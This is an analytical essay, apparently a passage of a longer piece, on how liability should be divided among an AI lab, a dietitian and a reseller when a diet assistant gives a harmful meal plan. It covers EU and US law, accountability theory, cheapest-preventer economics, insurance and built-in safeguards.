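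OpenAI's best argument is that the dietitian's instructions and the client's request determined the answer. That argument is stronger when the assistant repeats a dangerous sentence from an uploaded handout than when it writes a seven-day meal plan. The defendants in *Garcia* relied mainly on free speech and the claim that the app was not a product.

A directory that only lists assistants made and run by others has a much better claim to immunity. Apple and Google are in between. They did not write the replies that a reseller's app gives, but a client might complain about the companies' own conduct, such as a misleading safety label.

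The dietitian might try to use Section 230 as a defense herself, since it also covers users of online services and she did not write the plan. The defense would probably fail because she helped shape the reply, and the client's main complaint would be that she gave an unsuitable tool to someone in her care.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, whose application to software was disputed.

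This date is hard to apply to assistants that change constantly. If an assistant launched in 2025 harms a client in 2027, the old rules would normally apply. But a substantially changed product can count as a new one, so if the platform switched the assistant to a different model after launch, a court may have to decide whether that change was substantial.

An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. Damage includes medically recognised harm to mental health. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and the court must consider how people will foreseeably use it and the needs of the group it is meant for. A diet assistant for the general public will foreseeably reach some people with eating disorders, which helps an injured client argue that it was defective.

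OpenAI could still argue that the harm came from information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, which injured a reader. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive's preamble excludes information from the rules but includes software. The client would have to argue that the software was defective because it produced such a plan without first asking any questions. Conway drew a similar distinction in Florida, and it will probably be just as hard to apply in Europe.

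#### Who is liable

The manufacturer is liable first, meaning anyone who develops a product, has one developed, or puts their name on it as its maker. A dietitian with her own branded app could easily qualify, even if she works alone. For a custom GPT, OpenAI looks more like the manufacturer.

The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the product's manufacturer if the component was built into the product under the manufacturer's control. If the dietitian's app contains a defective OpenAI model, the client could sue either the dietitian or OpenAI for the full amount. The component maker has a defence if the defect came from the product's design or from the manufacturer's instructions. OpenAI would point to the sentence that told the model to meet whatever calorie target the client gave.

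Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it also becomes liable as a manufacturer. Unless product safety rules set their own threshold, a substantial modification must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and must create or increase a risk. Turning a general chatbot into a meal planner probably does not meet this test, because OpenAI invites people to write instructions. A therapist who turns one into a treatment for depression is more likely to meet it.

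An online marketplace can also be liable if it leads consumers to believe that it supplies the product itself and does not identify a responsible company in the EU within a month of the injured person's request.

#### Evidence, contracts and recourse

The directive makes it easier for the client to prove a claim. Once the client shows that the claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. For example, a court could order OpenAI to disclose its tests on eating disorders, but it could not get transcripts from the dietitian, who never had them. If a defendant refuses to disclose evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the client shows that the defect or link is likely. The defendant may try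 to rebut these presumptions.

No contract can exclude or limit this liability to the injured person, so OpenAI's cap would not defeat the claim. National law may reduce the compensation if the client was also at fault, but not because a third party contributed to the harm. The dietitian's prompt would therefore not reduce what OpenAI owes the client, though OpenAI might later recover some of the money from the dietitian.

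The directive lets a manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its own product agree in the contract not to seek repayment from that firm. If a clinic chain integrated the dietitian's diet module into its app, she could ask for such a promise, but the client could still sue her. The clause does not protect her when she is the one integrating OpenAI's model, and OpenAI is far too large to benefit from it. To recover from OpenAI, she would have to rely on national law and her contract.

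Each EU country must put the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025. If a country is late, a client there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, although courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. A practitioner should check whether her country's law implementing the directive is in force.

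The directive does not change negligence law. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made fault easier to prove in AI cases, so a claim that the dietitian was careless still depends on national rules.

### Bills that would divide the liability

Two US Senate bills from 2025 would divide liability in nearly opposite ways. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let injured people sue developers. As introduced, it would generally make a deployer liable as a developer only if the deployer substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. It would also restrict contracts that limit a developer's liability to deployers. The dietitian would benefit if writing a system prompt did not count as a substantial modification.

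Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from civil liability for AI errors when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their product to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish documents on how the model works, how it performs and what instructions shape its behaviour. The protection would not cover recklessness, and professionals would keep their ordinary duties.

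This exchange makes sense when a doctor reads an answer before acting on it. If courts extended the exchange to assistants that answer clients directly, the dietitian could become the only defendant for a plan she never saw. Congress could prevent this by limiting the immunity to output a professional reviewed. Bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse and would have to be reintroduced.

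A New York bill, S7263, would make a chatbot's "proprietor" liable if the chatbot gave advice that would count as unlicensed practice if a person gave it. As introduced, the bill excludes developers who only license their technology to a proprietor, and proprietors could not avoid liability by notifying users that they are talking to a chatbot. If the dietitian's app used OpenAI's API, the proprietor would be the dietitian or her reseller, and the bill would not cover OpenAI. With a custom GPT, OpenAI operates the chatbot and she deploys it, so the bill could apply to both.

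## Who should bear the loss

Senators Durbin and Hawley's bill would shift much of the loss caused by a harmful meal plan to the lab, while Senator Lummis's would leave more of it with the professional. Choosing between the bills depends on how the lab and the professional should share the loss, which is partly a question of fairness and partly one of cost.

### Many hands

In a 1980 article, the political theorist Dennis Thompson used the phrase "problem of many hands" to describe how it can be hard to hold any one official morally responsible for a government decision when so many contribute to it. *Accountability in a computerized society* (Nissenbaum, 1996) applied the idea to software and described three more obstacles to accountability. Developers treat bugs as inevitable, people blame the computer, and software companies keep ownership of their products while disclaiming liability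 for them.

An investigator could easily identify everyone involved in the dietitian's case: OpenAI, the dietitian, the client and perhaps a reseller. It is harder to decide whether any of them did something wrong. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) explain in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* that Nissenbaum's idea of blame requires both that a person caused the harm and that the person's action was faulty. OpenAI trained a model that writes low-calorie plans, which some people need. The dietitian wrote a sensible prompt with one omission, and the client kept a painful history private. Someone looking for a single culprit could reasonably clear each of them, leaving the client with the whole loss.

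Cooper, Laufer and colleagues suggest that creators who leave a model's intended use vague may share the blame when a specific use causes harm. That seems right for a lab that invites people to build assistants of every kind. The researchers also consider tracing such harms a solvable technical problem, though only if someone has kept the records.

### Moral crumple zones

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people near an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure and so protect the system's reputation, whereas a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

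One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct gauge for an important water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, although the plant's designers had built the misleading control room and its managers had ignored recurring trouble with the filters.

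The dietitian resembles those operators in some ways. She can't see her clients' conversations or prevent a change of model, and she is the one clients know by name. But unlike the operators, who hadn't designed their control room, she wrote the assistant's instructions and chose who received the link. Elish's argument is a good reason not to blame her for the model's behaviour, but it doesn't excuse her for sending all 60 clients the same assistant without asking about their health.

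#### An experiment with mock jurors

The client may also end up taking blame for the AI's failure. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 people in the United States to act as jurors in invented cases. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that built and deployed the AI, the person who used it, and the AI itself. They then learned that an AI cannot legally be at fault, and divided the fault again.

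About 36% of participants assigned some of the fault to the AI in at least one case. In 71 of the 97 verdicts where the AI was given a share of the fault, some of that share then moved to the victim or the user. This count assumes that the company should have absorbed the AI's whole share. If that share should instead be divided in proportion to the other parties' shares, the victim or user still received too much in 26 of 95 verdicts.

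In one case, a man with kidney disease asked a fit friend for a weight-loss plan. He had never told the friend about his illness. The friend gave him a diet from an AI and suggested adding a weekly fast, which put the man in hospital. On average, participants assigned the man 64% of the fault.

The man had ignored an explicit warning to see a doctor, his friend wasn't a professional, and the AI's diet hadn't caused the injury, so we can't apply the 64% to the dietitian's client. But jurors might still consider a client careless for not disclosing an illness, even if hiding it is a symptom.

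### Supply chains and the limits of what each party can see

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that the problem of many hands has changed. A software company used to assemble components into a product and could answer for the whole. Now several companies each run their own part as a service and keep control of it after the sale. A company can see only so far along this chain, and the paper calls that limit the "accountability horizon".

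To assess the risk of a meal planner, someone has to know both how the model behaves and who will use it. OpenAI knows more about the model and the dietitian knows more about the clients, so neither can assess the risk well alone. A reseller makes this worse. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation in the chain can add its own system prompt and usually can't see the others'. If a reseller told the model to keep users chatting for as long as possible, the dietitian might never find out.

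Cobbe and colleagues also describe an imbalance of power. A large provider hardly depends on any one customer, so it can offer a take-it-or-leave-it contract, disclaim responsibility and still control the service. The dietitian pays $240 a year and cannot negotiate. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that accountability should follow what each party does in the chain, even if its contract gives it a different role.

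*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. These criteria are sensible but conflict in the dietitian's case. OpenAI has more control over the answer, while she is better placed to learn about the client. The list doesn't specify which criterion matters more.

### The cheapest preventer

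One economic test for settling such conflicts puts liability on whoever can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this test to AI but adds that if several parties can each reduce the harm, any that faces no liability will probably spend too little on prevention.

Suppose practitioners run 10,000 small assistants, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of causing a $500,000 harm (these numbers are invented). The expected annual loss is $500 per assistant, or $5 million in total.

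| Precaution | Cost per year | Harm prevented per year | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every practitioner spends $2,000 on checks that halve the risk | $20 million | $2.5 million | $17.5 million worse off |
| The lab builds one shared safeguard that halves the risk | $1 million | $2.5 million | $1.5 million better off |
| Every practitioner spends $20 on screening clients, which prevents a fifth of the harm | $200,000 | $1 million | $800,000 better off |

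The lab's safeguard prevents as much harm as the practitioners' separate checks at a twentieth of the cost, because the lab builds it once. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives another reason not to rely on separate checks. A business that tests its AI pays the full cost, but much of the benefit goes to others who learn from the results. If the dietitian spent a week finding out how a model fails, the other 9,999 practitioners would benefit without paying her.

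The result is reversed for screening, because the practitioner is better placed to do it. Adding a question to an intake form takes almost no effort, and only the practitioner can decide not to give a client the assistant. The lab could have the model ask about eating disorders, but the lab doesn't know the client and can't arrange an appointment instead.

Both the safeguard and the screening are worth having. If they work independently, the safeguard reduces the yearly loss from $5 million to $2.5 million, and screening prevents a fifth of the remainder, saving another $500,000 at a cost of $200,000. If only the lab or only the practitioner were liable, the other would have little financial reason to take a worthwhile precaution.

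The result also depends on the number of assistants and the risk of harm. The lab's safeguard saves $250 per assistant, so it covers its cost only if it protects at least 4,000 assistants. The $2,000 checks would pay for themselves in a practice where the yearly chance of harm was above 1 in 125. The chance might well be higher than that at an eating-disorder clinic, so a court could expect more testing from the clinic than from a general dietitian.

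#### Is the client the cheapest preventer?

A lab's lawyer could object that the client could have prevented the harm more easily than anyone else, by taking ten seconds to type "I used to have an eating disorder".

This ignores how hard it can be for someone with that illness to say so. Making the client bear the loss would probably not change their behaviour either. If the risk of a relapse doesn't persuade them to speak, the risk of losing compensation is unlikely to. The argument is stronger against a healthy adult who lies about their age to get past a safeguard.

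### Dividing the loss by type of failure

Which party could most easily have prevented a loss depends on what went wrong, so no single party should bear every loss. The table applies this test to the failures an investigator might find.

| What went wrong | Who could prevent it most cheaply | Who should bear the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives dangerous advice despite reasonable instructions | Lab | Lab |
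| The practitioner writes a harmful instruction, such as telling the model not to question low targets | Practitioner, though the lab could block some well-known dangers | Mainly the practitioner |
| The prompt lacks an instruction about a well-known danger | Lab, by asking every builder about it | Lab, if it never asked; otherwise the practitioner |
| A handout is wrong or unsuitable for the client | Practitioner | Practitioner |
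| The practitioner gives the assistant to an unsuitable client | Practitioner | Practitioner, if reasonable screening would have revealed the problem |
| A new model is less safe than the old one | Platform, by testing before the switch | Platform |
| A reseller's hidden prompt causes the failure | Reseller | Reseller |

For the 800-calorie plan, OpenAI should bear the larger share of the loss if it could easily have made the model check before writing such a plan and never asked the dietitian how to handle such requests. If she didn't ask the client about eating disorders, she should bear some of the loss too. If she asked and the client denied having one, her share should be small or zero.

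A court may not have the evidence it needs to divide the loss this way. Nobody knows the real figures that the invented numbers stand for, and the lab has most of the data that could help estimate them. If the lab refused to disclose its own tests of a precaution, a court could reasonably assume that the precaution was cheap and effective.

### When the practitioner can't pay

Legal responsibility has less effect on someone who can't pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 who may cause $100,000 of harm. That person will treat the possible penalty as $30,000, because nobody can collect more.

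In the invented example, a practitioner with $100,000 in assets and no insurance could lose at most that amount. Her expected liability is $100 a year (1/1,000 × $100,000), while the expected harm is $500. A precaution that costs $80 and halves the risk would prevent $250 of expected harm. But if she is liable whether or not she was careless, it would save her only $50, so she won't take it if she cares only about money.

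Shavell shows that negligence law reduces this problem. If the $80 precaution counts as reasonable care, taking it frees her from liability. She would spend $80 to avoid an expected $100 in liability, so the precaution is worth taking. If it cost $150, she would skip it again, even though it would prevent more than $150 in harm.

Real dietitians also have consciences, as well as reputations and licences to protect, so many would take the precaution anyway. But a well-meaning practitioner might still skip it if she has never estimated the $500,000 risk and compares the $80 only with her own budget.

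A large lab can afford to pay damages, but its contract may limit what it pays just as having no money would. If courts always upheld OpenAI's $100 limit for clients with free accounts, the company's expected liability across all 10,000 assistants would be $1,000 a year instead of $5 million, and it would have almost no financial reason to build the $1 million safeguard.

### Sole or joint liability

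The simplest proposal is to make the practitioner solely liable. The client knows her name and could pursue a single claim in a nearby court. The practitioner also profits from the assistant and decides which clients use it. In theory, she could refuse to buy from any lab that didn't protect her against the model's errors, which would push labs to improve.

That market pressure is weak when all the labs offer similar terms and she can't judge their models. Her assets are also too small to cover the harm. In the example, a client who suffered $500,000 in harm could collect at most $100,000 from an uninsured practitioner, and the lab would have little reason to build the cheapest safeguard.

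Under joint and several liability, a client can collect the full compensation from any defendant who is partly at fault. Suppose a jury assigns 60% of a $500,000 loss to the lab and 40% to the dietitian, who can pay only $100,000. If each is liable only for its own share, the client gets $300,000 from the lab and $100,000 from the dietitian. Under joint and several liability, the lab also has to cover the missing $100,000.

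Nguyen and colleagues propose joint liability for everyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI. Critics might worry that jurors would invent a little fault to make a rich company pay. The researchers tested joint liability and three other rules with sharp cut-offs. After learning the rule, participants crossed a cut-off in only 10 of 258 verdicts, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. One participant who did so raised the company's share in the weight-loss case from zero to 10%, reasoning that it could have trained the AI to ask about existing conditions. This is a good argument, though it may have been an excuse to compensate the victim.

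The strongest objection to the rule is that a lab that is 1% at fault might have to pay nearly everything, and could respond by refusing to serve small practices. The rule can also hurt the dietitian, because a client could collect the lab's share from her. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge the cost to small businesses, but they leave the division of the loss between a model's developer and a separate deployer mainly to contracts, since both are likely to be corporations that can negotiate. That reasoning doesn't apply to a dietitian who clicks "accept" on terms she can't negotiate.

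A legislature could answer much of this objection by making joint liability apply only to the lab. If the lab's share of the fault exceeded a modest threshold, such as 10%, it would have to cover whatever the practitioner couldn't pay. The practitioner would never owe more than her own share.

### Compulsory insurance

In the example, fair insurance for the full $500,000 would cost $500 a year before the insurer's expenses. An uninsured practitioner expects to lose only $100 a year, so the other $400 of the premium would cover losses that she would otherwise leave to her clients. She may therefore not buy insurance unless she has to. With 60 clients, the premium is a little over $8 per client.

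*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that studies of environmental harm found strong evidence of the judgment-proof problem, and that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes. In a study it cites, the economist Judson Boomhower found that an insurance requirement for oil and gas producers in Texas improved small firms' environmental record but also reduced their production. Compulsory insurance might likewise make small practices safer and lead some to stop offering assistants.

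Insurance can also make people less careful, because the insurer pays for their mistakes. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe how careful their customers are, and to weaken it when they can't. An insurer could check the dietitian's intake form, system prompt and test results, and charge her less for good ones. It could not check her monitoring of a custom GPT, because she can't see the conversations herself.

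A legislature could instead require practitioners to own enough assets to pay for the harm. But requiring $500,000 in assets would exclude most solo dietitians, including careful ones who could easily afford the $500 expected loss. Requiring insurance is better, preferably through group policies that professional bodies negotiate. Coaches without such a body would need another way to buy coverage, or their clients would remain the least protected.

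### Credential checks

Labs could also check who practitioners are before letting them offer assistants to vulnerable clients. This would exclude impostors and give an injured client a real person to sue. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that checks like those banks run on new customers could help AI providers understand what their customers intend.

They also note that such checks reveal only one or two steps of the chain. A lab that checks a reseller still won't know who the reseller's customers are.

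A licence doesn't show that its holder can write a safe prompt, so checking insurance would be more useful than checking professional titles. A platform could ask for proof of insurance that covers advice from an AI and refuse to host high-risk assistants without it. Coaches could qualify on the same terms as dietitians, and the insurer would have its own reasons to ask about screening and testing.

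### Safeguards that practitioners can't switch off

A built-in safeguard prevents some harm even when the practitioner is careless, uninsured or unaware of the danger. It also protects clients who would never sue. Shavell includes direct safety rules among the remedies for people who can't pay for the harm they cause, because these rules don't depend on the threat of a lawsuit.

The best objection is that a safeguard can also block harmless requests. The 10,000 practitioners might have 600,000 clients. Suppose the safeguard blocks one harmless request per client per year, and each client would have paid $2.50 for the answer. That costs clients $1.5 million, which cancels the safeguard's entire net benefit in the example. Some patients on a supervised diet would lose much more than $2.50 from a blocked request.

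As a safeguard, the assistant could ask a question first, unless the practitioner has already set that client's target. This would burden these clients less than a refusal. The lab should publish how often it blocks legitimate requests, because otherwise it has an incentive to choose a strict rule that protects it from lawsuits and leaves clients with a less useful assistant.

Safety rules do not compensate anyone, however. In the invented example, four clients a year are still injured with both the shared safeguard and the screening in place, and their harm totals $2 million. If everyone took reasonable care, those four clients would bear the whole loss under negligence law.

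According to Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review recent work, the problem of many hands has already led to arguments for strict liability. If the lab had to compensate the four clients without proof of carelessness, it could recover the $2 million by charging each practitioner $200 more a year, nearly doubling the price of a $240 subscription. Careful practitioners would pay as much as careless ones unless the lab varied its prices. Spreading the loss this way would still be fairer than leaving four clients with losses of $500,000 each.
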